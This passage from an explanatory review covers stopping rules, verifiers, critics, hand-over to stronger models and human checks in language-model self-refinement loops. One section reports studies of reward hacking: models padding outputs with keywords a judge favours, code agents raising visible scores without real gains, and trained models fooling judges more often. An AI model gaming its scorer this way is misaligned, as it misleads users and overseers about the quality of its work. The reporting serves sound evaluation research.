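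For prose without a reliable score, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes stopping when the text has barely changed for several rounds. This is easy to measure and avoids spending tokens on rounds that only change hyphens. However, a model can run out of changes to make while the draft still has serious faults.

### When the verifier's votes are unreliable

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the verifier makes mistakes and the reviser sometimes makes drafts worse. Its method, VRR-Stop, collects eight separate votes from the verifier on each draft and uses them to estimate the probability that the draft is right. It revises only while that probability is below the break-even point, $R/(R+H)$.

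The estimate depends on how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake. Let $f$ and $s$ again be the shares of right and wrong drafts that it rejects, this time for a single vote. If the draft was right with probability $b_0$ before the votes, and $k$ of $M$ votes accept it, the new probability $b$ satisfies

$$\frac{b}{1-b} = \frac{b_0}{1-b_0}\left(\frac{1-f}{1-s}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{f}{s}\right)^{M-k}.$$

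A verifier's acceptance is weak evidence that a draft is right if the verifier also accepts most wrong drafts, and its rejection is weak evidence that a draft is wrong if it also rejects most right ones. After a revision, the method raises or lowers $b$ according to the repair and damage rates, then collects new votes.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-3B answered GSM8K problems and voted on whether its own answers were right. Its first drafts were right 70% of the time. In individual votes, it accepted wrong drafts 36% of the time and rejected right ones 18% of the time. Revision fixed 32% of wrong drafts but spoiled 79% of right ones, so it improves accuracy on average only when a draft has less than a 29% chance of being right. At these rates, if the model accepts the first draft in four of eight votes, the draft has a 27% chance of being right and the loop should revise it. With five acceptances,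 the chance is 75% and the loop should stop.

The damage rate is so high because Wu and colleagues deliberately changed numbers or conditions in the reviser's copy of the problem but left the verifier's copy intact. In one case, the first draft correctly gave \$75 but got only four of the eight votes. In the reviser's copy, a charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10, so the reviser changed the answer to \$40, and the verifier accepted this with six votes. By the formula, even someone who knew all the error rates would have given the wrong answer an 81% chance of being right.

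The table compares VRR-Stop with never revising, with always revising five times, and with a more cautious method called VRR-Guard:

| Generator and reviser's copy of the problem | First draft | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct copy | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered copy | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered copy | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
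| Mistral-7B, altered copy | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered copy | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The paper's headline result is the 60.6-point lead over always revising five times, shown in the second row. That row uses a sabotaged reviser, which few people would knowingly run five times, and the 2.2-point lead over not revising is within the noise. With the correct copy, always revising five times did best.

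VRR-Stop's advantage over simpler rules is also uncertain. For the first draft in the second row, the calculation above amounts to stopping when a majority of votes accept. Majority stopping scored 69.0%, and VRR-Stop with the true error rates scored 69.4%. With estimated rates, VRR-Stop scored 72.2%, even though it underestimated the share of wrong drafts accepted by 19 points. That error gives each acceptance more weight, so the loop revises less, which helps when revision is this destructive.

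In the last row, the votes contain almost no information, since Llama accepted 36% of wrong drafts and 39% of right ones. VRR-Stop estimated that Llama rejected only 8% of right drafts, when the true figure was 61%. The method therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and revised right answers until most were wrong.

VRR-Guard returns the best draft so far without estimating any rates. A new draft replaces that one only if it gets at least five more votes out of eight, so a draft that starts with four votes can never be replaced. This makes VRR-Guard close to never revising, which is why it avoided the collapse with Llama and missed about half of the available gain in the first row. Wu and colleagues suggest using it when a labelled sample shows that the verifier can hardly distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. They tested the two methods separately, so the experiments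 don't show how well a loop would switch between them.

### Confidence as a signal to stop

A revision loop can also use the model's confidence in each token it wrote. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, trained a small controller on this signal. Their method, CoRefine, averages a long solution's token confidences into 16 numbers. From these, the controller chooses whether to accept the answer, re-examine the reasoning or try a different approach. In their data, wrong solutions tended to begin with slightly higher confidence than right ones and end with lower confidence, so the pattern over the whole solution matters more than confidence at any one point.

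CoRefine made about 2.7 attempts per problem, which the paper describes as a roughly 190-fold reduction in tokens. That figure is the ratio of 512 attempts to 2.7, and the baseline is a majority vote over 512 solutions. The measured savings in tokens against that vote ranged from 62-fold to 286-fold. The paper also reports a vote over 20. These are the results for DeepSeek-8B on four mathematics contests, with total tokens in millions:

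| Contest | One attempt | Vote over 512 | Tokens | Vote over 20 | Tokens | CoRefine | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.0% | 85.3% | 355 | 90.6% | 18.5 | 90.0% | 3.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 77.4% | 82.0% | 401 | 86.7% | 17.2 | 86.7% | 3.9 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 356 | 91.3% | 17.8 | 86.7% | 4.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.0% | 69.3% | 449 | 72.6% | 17.4 | 81.3% | 7.3 |

The vote over 20 attempts was more accurate than the vote over 512 on three of the four contests, so most of the reported reduction in tokens comes from comparing CoRefine with a needlessly large vote. CoRefine still used 58% to 80% fewer tokens than the vote over 20 and did much better on HMMT, but it scored 4.6 points lower on BRUMO, where it also did worse with the other two models. The tokens it used would have been enough for a vote over about four attempts on most contests and eight on HMMT. The main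 comparisons don't include a vote that small, so they can't show that the controller used its tokens better than voting would have.

A method can use fewer tokens and still take longer. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than a vote over 20 attempts but took 38% longer, because its attempts had to run one after another.

Jin and colleagues also report that the answer was right on 92.6% of problems where the controller confidently decided to stop, meaning that at least half of its decisions were to stop. This happened on 94 of the 120 problems, in a variant that starts with four parallel attempts. On HMMT, the hardest contest, 80% of these answers were right. The test appears to include problems from the controller's training data, since it covers all 30 problems in each contest and the researchers had set aside 30% of them for training.

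### A rising score can hide a worse draft

Keeping the best draft protects a loop against bad revisions. *RSIGame* (2026), a system that develops video games over many rounds, stores the best version and stops when the score levels off, at round 21 of 30 in one run. When the system was building *Lawn Guardians*, a round of new artwork and a later round of changes to the game's feedback both lowered the score, and it kept neither version. A rival system without this protection peaked at 81.5 and ended at 65.7.

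The highest-scoring draft is not always the best one. A score reflects both the draft's quality and the scorer's mistakes, so picking the highest score favours drafts that the scorer overrates. More rounds give the loop more chances to produce one, and a generator that reads the scorer's comments may learn what the scorer overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises without a matching improvement in quality.

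In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model score and criticise a college application essay while another revised it, for five rounds. Both copies had the same written criteria, and neither was told to raise the score. Three people then graded each version without seeing the others. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the model and the human graders. GPT-4 also scored its essays too highly, but their human scores were still rising at the end.

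The history available to the judge made a large difference to its scores. A copy of GPT-3.5 that was given each essay on its own scored them close to how humans did. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the judge and the author model were given the same number of earlier rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. A loop that chooses its final draft by score should therefore at least use a judge that hasn't been given the earlier exchange, although a judge that is a copy of the author model can still share its preferences.

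Newer work finds the same problem when scores come from programs rather than opinions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which also appears as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), let agents optimise code against visible tasks and checked the results on hidden ones. On KernelBench, a benchmark for speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the visible score without improving results on the hidden tasks. The share was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The rate rose with longer runs, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agents criticise their own work reduced the rate by 17 to 19 points in some KernelBench settings but did not reliably help on ALE-Bench.

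The generator doesn't need to break any rules for this to happen. In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program was revising another model's instructions to improve them, and a judge rewarded explanations that used certain keywords. The program added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those keywords. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. Training against a judge can have a similar effect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for answers its judge accepted. The model's accuracy stayed flat, but the share of its wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%.

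Even a scorer that makes no random mistakes can approve a series of harmful changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this with programs that face a time limit. Suppose a program solves ten problems, all too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each revision makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one, which raises the score by one point. After five revisions the score is 5, but the program solves only five problems. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version would return this last version, which is the worst. A final check with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

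### Critics that steer a search the wrong way

A critic can do harm even when the scores are sound and the loop always keeps its best result. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches for a good prediction model. Each search could try 8 of 96 ready-made designs and returned the one that did best on validation data. In one version, a language model assessed the results so far and picked the next design, while the other version picked designs at random. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

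With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets, typically by about 0.03. On the worst dataset, AUC was 0.68 with the critic and 0.93 without it. Even well-informed guidance beat random search by at most about 0.005.

A bad suggestion can't remove the best design already found, but it uses up one of the eight tries. Du and colleagues tested the effect of bad suggestions by substituting them for a good search policy's choices. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by less than 0.005. Deliberately poor designs did much more damage, but usually not until they made up 60% to 90% of the rounds. In one run with the real critic, the model kept praising an early success while proposing steadily worse alternatives.

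A simple model shows how useful a critic has to be. Suppose a share $q$ of its suggestions are good, each worth $m$ random tries, and a share $w$ are wasted. The rest are no better or worse than random. Over $T$ rounds, the search is then worth on average

$$T\,(1 + q(m-1) - w)$$

random tries, so the critic can help only if $q(m-1) > w$. If 20% of its suggestions are worth three random tries each and 30% are wasted, ten rounds are worth 11 random tries. If it wastes 50%, they are worth 9. Du and colleagues show that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit, and they didn't measure these shares for real critics.

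Better critics did less harm, but a critic's size alone didn't reliably predict how much harm it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within 0.006 of random search on all six datasets where the researchers tried it, while Llama-3.3-70B scored below random search on five. With 250 designs and 20 rounds, the 8B critic's largest loss disappeared. The largest losses also occurred when the critic always gave its most probable response. Because a single call both assessed the results and chose the next design, the experiment can't separate bad criticism from bad design choices.

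A simple gate made the search choose its next design at random whenever the critic's latest suggestion failed to improve on the best one so far. Averaged over six datasets, the critic-guided search finished 0.0054 below random search without the gate and 0.0005 above random search with it. The gate didn't guarantee a good result on every dataset, because it acts only after the critic has used up a try.

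## When to change the critic, split the task or call in a tool or a person

Another round runs the same generator and critic on the same material. If the same objections keep coming back, or the drafts change without improving, the money may be better spent on switching to a different model, splitting the task into smaller pieces, running a check that produces new facts, or asking someone who knows the answer.

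### A model that fails differently

A second model is worth trying when the first keeps failing in the same way. Moshkov and colleagues measured this when they chose how to spend the first round of NVIDIA's olympiad search. They had three versions of Nemotron: the general release, one trained further by reinforcement learning, and one trained further on example proofs and critiques. These are the marks their outside jury gave to the top-ranked proofs of 30 problems, out of 210:

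| Attempts per problem | Tokens generated (billions) | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement version | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 from the reinforcement version | 1.59 | 139 |
| 128 from the examples version | 1.60 | 127 |
| 128 from the reinforcement version, 64 from the examples version | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 from the reinforcement version, 128 from the general release | 1.06 | 140 |

Doubling the reinforcement version's attempts added four marks. Spending about the same number of extra tokens on the examples version added 24, even though that version did worse on its own. With 128 attempts each, the two versions together produced accepted proofs for 18 problems. Only the examples version solved five of these, and the reinforcement version solved only one of the five when given twice as many attempts.

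The general release added little, but the choice of problems put it at a disadvantage. Ten of the 30 problems were included because none of its proofs for them had been accepted in a preliminary run. The comparison also covers only first attempts, so it doesn't show that a second generator beats another round of revision.

A second critic needs different errors too. Used alone, the examples version accepted 38 right proofs and eight wrong ones in the audit of 300 proofs. The published rates imply that a second critic with a veto would have removed these:

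| Second critic | Wrong proofs vetoed (of 8) | Right proofs vetoed (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement version | 6 | 15 |
| General release | 2 | 8 |

The general release vetoed 25% of the wrong proofs and 21% of the right ones, so its objections were hardly better than random. The reinforcement version vetoed 75% of the wrong proofs and 39% of the right ones. The sample is small, with only eight wrong proofs, but any team can run the same test by having a person mark work that its current critic has passed, then checking whether the candidate critic objects more often to the bad pieces than to the good ones.

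A model from another company may seem a safe choice, but its errors often overlap with the first model's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another and on similar questions. The panel was worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully beat its best single member. The standard formula for correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$, the judges are worth

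$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.3.

Changing the type of judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind to the other gained little. There is still a reason to avoid a critic from the generator's own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested, and related much of the effect to how probable the judge finds the text.

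Sometimes the existing critic only needs better instructions. In early runs of Anthropic's application builder, the evaluator found real problems, then judged them minor and approved the work. The engineer read the evaluator's logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt to address them. After several rounds of this, he considered its grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

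### Splitting the work

Splitting the task helps when a draft has many parts and each revision fixes one while breaking another. Suppose a draft has $n$ parts, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole draft is right with probability $p^n$, so the generator needs $1/p^n$ complete drafts on average to get one with no errors. If a reliable check can pass or fail each part separately, the generator has to redo only the failed parts, and it writes the equivalent of $1/p$ drafts on average. With ten parts and $p = 0.8$, that is 1.25 drafts instead of 9.3.

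The saving depends on the check. If it passes a share $m$ of wrong parts and all the right ones, an accepted part is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)m}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and a check that misses one wrong part in five, each accepted part is right 95% of the time, but all ten are right only 61% of the time. Checking each part separately also misses faults in how the parts fit together. One part of a program might return prices in cents while another expects dollars, and each could pass its own test. Splitting therefore suits work whose parts have clear requirements and few connections, and the assembled result still needs a check.

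Anthropic's first application builder, which used Claude Opus 4.5, split the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner divided the retro game program's 16 features among ten sprints, and the generator built one feature at a time. Before coding each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The level editor sprint had 27 test criteria. The evaluator also graded each sprint on broader qualities, such as functionality and design, and sent the work back if any score fell below the minimum.

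With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints, and the model still worked coherently for more than two hours on the music program. He kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The versions with and without sprints built different programs, so he had no direct measure of what the sprints contributed. Still, removing one component at a time, as he did, is a sensible way to find out whether a new model needs the old structure. When he had earlier cut many components at once, the results got worse and he was unsure which ones mattered.

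An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed the work divided differently. It tended to wrap up too soon as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and summarising the earlier conversation didn't solve this. The fix was to start a fresh copy of the model with a written account of the work so far and the next steps. If a loop starts cutting work short or losing earlier details late in a long session, a handover like this may help more than a new critic.

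These systems split the task in advance. An alternative is to attempt the whole task and split it only after a failure. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that no depth of splitting suits every task, and describes a method called ADaPT that adjusts the size of each piece based on how the work goes. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares five ways of splitting on performance and cost, then chooses one for each task. Splitting after a failure is reasonable, but it has little direct support without a test that starts from the same stalled drafts and compares splitting the task with another round of critique and revision, using the same number of tokens for each.

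### Handing over to a stronger model

A small model may be unable to solve a task however the task is divided. A cheap system then needs a rule for when to pay for a stronger model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes one that can act before the small model has even finished its answer. It works like this:

1. The developer runs the small model on tasks with known answers and records how uncertain the model was at each token. This shows how much more common each level of uncertainty is in successful runs than in failed ones.
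2. On a new task, the system starts from the small model's usual success rate, written as odds. A rate of 60% gives odds of 1.5.
3. After each token, the system multiplies the odds by the ratio for the uncertainty it has just observed. If that level is half as common in successful runs, the odds fall to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of success.
4. The system compares the expected cost of finishing with the expected cost of handing over.
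5. If handing over is cheaper, the small model stops. The stronger model receives the task and a text summary of the work so far.

For step 4, let $b$ be the current chance that the small model will succeed and $q$ the chance that the stronger one will. A wrong answer costs $L$, handing over costs $\gamma$, and each of the $n$ remaining tokens costs $\kappa$. Finishing costs $n\kappa + (1-b)L$ on average, and handing over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$, so the system should hand over when

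$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{n\kappa}{L}.$$

In Shaikh's simulation, $q$ is 0.9, and the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The threshold is 0.83 after the first token and 0.75 at the end. Since the small model starts with a 60% chance of success, the rule hands over 62% of the tasks after a single token. This is too early, because one more token adds very little penalty and may show that the small model is doing well.

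Shaikh's better version accounts for the value of waiting by working backwards from the last token. Early on, it hands over only when the chance of success is below about 2% to 8%, and at the end it uses the 75% threshold. It reached 96.0% accuracy with average compute of 0.111, compared with 93.4% and 0.129 for the simple rule. The simulation is optimistic because it assumes the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time however hard the task is.

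The test on real models used a simpler rule, with one fixed threshold and an estimate based on running averages of the uncertainty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Solved (of 257) | Tokens relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Finish first, then hand over the least confident answers | 75.0% | 1.41 |
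| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Large model alone | 80.9% | |

The system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. The last column counts tokens from both models equally. If a token from the larger model costs nearly five times as much, in line with its size, the system would cost almost twice as much as the small model alone, by a rough estimate. It would still be much cheaper than waiting for every answer to finish. This was one run with one pair of models, and Shaikh chose the operating point from results on the same tasks.

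The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong. Handing any of those 43 to the larger model is wasted effort, and an estimate of the small model's chance of success can't identify them.

### Disagreement as a signal

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, start from the gain a hand-over would bring: the chance that the stronger model is right minus the chance that the weaker model's answer is right. Both chances are hard to know without an answer key. The paper therefore approximates the gain with

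$$\Pr(Y_s \neq y_w) - \Pr(Y_s \neq Y_s'),$$

where $y_w$ is the weaker model's answer and $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ are two independent answers from the stronger one. The first term is how often the stronger model would disagree with the weaker one, and the second is how often it would disagree with itself.

In the pencil problem, suppose the weaker model answers 68. If the stronger model would answer 78 on 80% of attempts, 68 on 10% and 88 on 10%, it disagrees with the weaker model 90% of the time and with itself 34% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.56, so handing the problem to the stronger model looks worthwhile. If the stronger model would instead spread its answers evenly over ten numbers, including 68, both rates would be 90% and the score would be zero. The score would still be high if the stronger model confidently gave a wrong answer other than 68.

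Asking the stronger model many times would defeat the purpose. Noorani and colleagues instead collect answers from both models in advance and train small predictors to estimate the two terms from the task and the weaker model's answer. The training needs a way to tell whether two answers agree, but no correct answers. These are the accuracies when the system may hand over 20% of the tasks, with one answer from the weaker model:

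| Rule for choosing what to hand over | Mathematics | Database queries | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hand-overs | 38.0% | 49.9% | 44.7% |
| Weaker model's token uncertainty | 46.8% | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| Predictor trained on correct answers | 46.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Disagreement between the models | 46.4% | 60.5% | 51.8% |
| Disagreement minus self-disagreement | 51.3% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| Perfect choice | 57.8% | 69.8% | 64.6% |

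The full score did best on all three tasks, even against a predictor trained on correct answers. That predictor estimates whether the weaker model is wrong, but not whether the stronger one would do better. The self-disagreement term added 4.9 points in mathematics and almost nothing on the other two tasks. When the weaker model could write eight answers and the system could hand over half the mathematics problems, checking how well the answers agreed did slightly better than the full score.

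The rule also worked for agents that take many steps, where it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. Two actions count as the same if they make the same change, for example by calling the same function with identical arguments. Subtracting self-disagreement clearly helped on an online shopping task with a specialised stronger model, but made no reliable difference on a set of tool-calling tasks where the stronger model struggled.

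### Stalled progress and missing knowledge

Another signal is stalled progress. Kadu and Krishnan (2026), in *ReflexGrad*, tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game. A model scores each of the agent's actions for progress from 0 to 10. Normally, the system makes small changes to the agent's instructions every three steps. After five scores in a row below 4, it diagnoses the cause and writes a new plan, which the agent follows for five steps without further changes. The same model does all of this, without help from a stronger one.

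In one episode, the agent tries to heat a tomato on the stove and makes no progress. The diagnosis is that heating requires the microwave, and the new plan succeeds. With Qwen3-8B, small changes alone solved 61.2% of the tasks, diagnosis alone solved 42.5%, and the combination solved 75.4%. With GPT-5, triggering after three or seven low scores instead of five changed the success rate by less than four points, so the exact threshold doesn't seem critical. Kadu and Krishnan did not test a system that made new plans on a fixed schedule. That comparison would show whether the stall signal mattered.

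The ReflexGrad paper describes Self-Refine as a compute-matched comparison, but Self-Refine made about 55 calls per task to ReflexGrad's 100. It solved 68.7% of tasks with the help of one worked example, which ReflexGrad did not have. ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on its current state and goal, also used one worked example and solved 80.6% with only about ten calls per task. Showing the agent how one task is done may therefore take fewer calls than an elaborate recovery method.

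ReflexGrad failed 33 tasks in one run with Qwen3-8B, 21 of them because the model lacked a fact about the game's world, such as which appliance heats food. The diagnosis step could detect that a tomato wasn't getting hot, but the same model still lacked the missing fact when it wrote a new plan. A loop that identifies the problem correctly but still proposes the wrong remedy probably needs a reference work, a worked example or a tool.

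In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a system that separates writing from checking. A worker writes the solution and can look up facts in a wiki. An independent reviewer reads the solution without seeing the worker's reasoning. For mathematics, a program also checks the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The solution goes back to the worker if there is any objection.

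The program checks every step, but the system still needs a reviewer because an agent can prove an easier theorem than the one in the question. The program guards against this by comparing the result with a trusted formal statement, but someone first has to translate the question correctly into formal terms. When the system translates physics problems itself, a reviewer rejects statements that leave out a physical law or assume the answer.

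On 100 research-level problems, GPT-5.6 working as a single agent solved 34 and made no further progress after about 30 hours. The full system solved 63 over 150 hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system used more computation, and they did not test its parts separately on these problems, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the wiki, the reviewer or the proof checker. But the results show that a model can stall for a long time without having reached its limit.

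The same support can be worth very different amounts to different models. These are scores out of 100 on the 2026 International Chemistry Olympiad, where the wiki drew on textbooks and older problems:

| Model | Single agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.0 | 97.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.8 | 58.8 |

Kimi K3 gained 32 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 started only 6 to 10 points lower but gained at most four. A tool may therefore need a more capable model to use it, so a team should test the tool and the model together.

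### What a person can add

Some questions need a person because no file or test can answer them. For example, Claude can't hear, so when it evaluated Anthropic's music program, it could check whether the buttons worked but not whether the music was good. A person is also the natural last check on important work that every available model approves, because the models may all miss the same problem.

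At the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA's verifier and the outside jury of other companies' models both recognised that two proofs were incomplete, yet gave them about twice the credit they deserved. But such outside models can sometimes catch an error that one company's models all miss. All three Nemotron versions had passed a proof containing a false symmetry claim, and the jury gave it no marks.

A person doesn't have to check everything. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's approval is likely to reflect a shared error, and checks only those approvals against evidence. A team could use the same approach to decide which approvals a person should see.

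How much time a person needs depends on what they are asked to do. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, finance professionals compared three model-written answers to a business question, chose the best and suggested improvements. Each comparison took less than five minutes, while writing an answer from scratch takes an estimated two to four hours. Several people reviewed each question, so payments in the main round were about \$11 per question. Their suggestions averaged only 12 words, such as a request to put the most recent year first.

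A model then revised the winning answers, using either the written comments or just the votes. Another 100 professionals rated the results without knowing which was which:

| Version | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original winner | 6.87 |
| Revised using the comments | 7.33 |
| Revised using only the votes | 7.29 |

The written comments added almost nothing to the average beyond the votes. The study didn't test revision without human input, so we can't confidently credit even the half-point gain to the experts. Answers rated 9 or 10 fell by 2.2 points on average after revision, while the weakest rose by up to four. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because an answer that happens to get unusually high ratings will tend to look worse in any comparison. But the pattern also fits the evidence that revision does the most harm when the draft is already good.

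An agent that works alone must decide when to interrupt someone. Shaikh's inequality can guide that decision too, with the person in place of the stronger model and $\gamma$ as the cost of their time.

### A procedure for a stalled task

The following procedure is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it as a whole. Suppose a model is writing a memo on next year's staffing costs for five library branches. After three rounds, the figure for the Eastside branch keeps switching between \$426,000 and \$462,000, and the critic objects to both.

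1. **Save the best draft.** Moshkov and colleagues found that aggressive filtering of unpromising proofs could discard some that later led to correct ones. The team should keep the memo even if it changes everything else.
2. **Run any cheap check that could settle the objection.** A script adds up the Eastside payroll. The current staff cost \$426,000, and a vacant post would add \$36,000. Both figures are correct sums, so the critic and the generator disagree about what to count.
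3. **Change the model that is failing.** If the script had shown a plain error and the generator had repeated it, the team should try another generator. If the script had confirmed the figure and the critic had still objected, the team should correct the critic's instructions or replace it. Neither happened here.
4. **Split the work if repairs keep breaking other parts.** If fixing Eastside had upset the other branches, the model should prepare five separate tables, check each against the payroll, and then check that they add up and use the same pay rates. Here the other branches are stable.
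5. **Ask a person about whatever the evidence can't settle.** The finance officer gets one question, with both figures: should the budget include the vacant post?

Suppose the officer is right 95% of the time, each answer takes \$10 of the officer's time, and a wrong figure would cost \$2,000 to correct later. If we ignore the small cost of further rounds, the model should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below $0.95 - 10/2000$, or 94.5%. It has no basis for preferring either figure, so its chance is about 50% and it should ask. If the memo were a rough sketch and a mistake would cost \$20, the threshold would be 45%, so the model should pick a figure and state in the memo whether it includes the vacant post.
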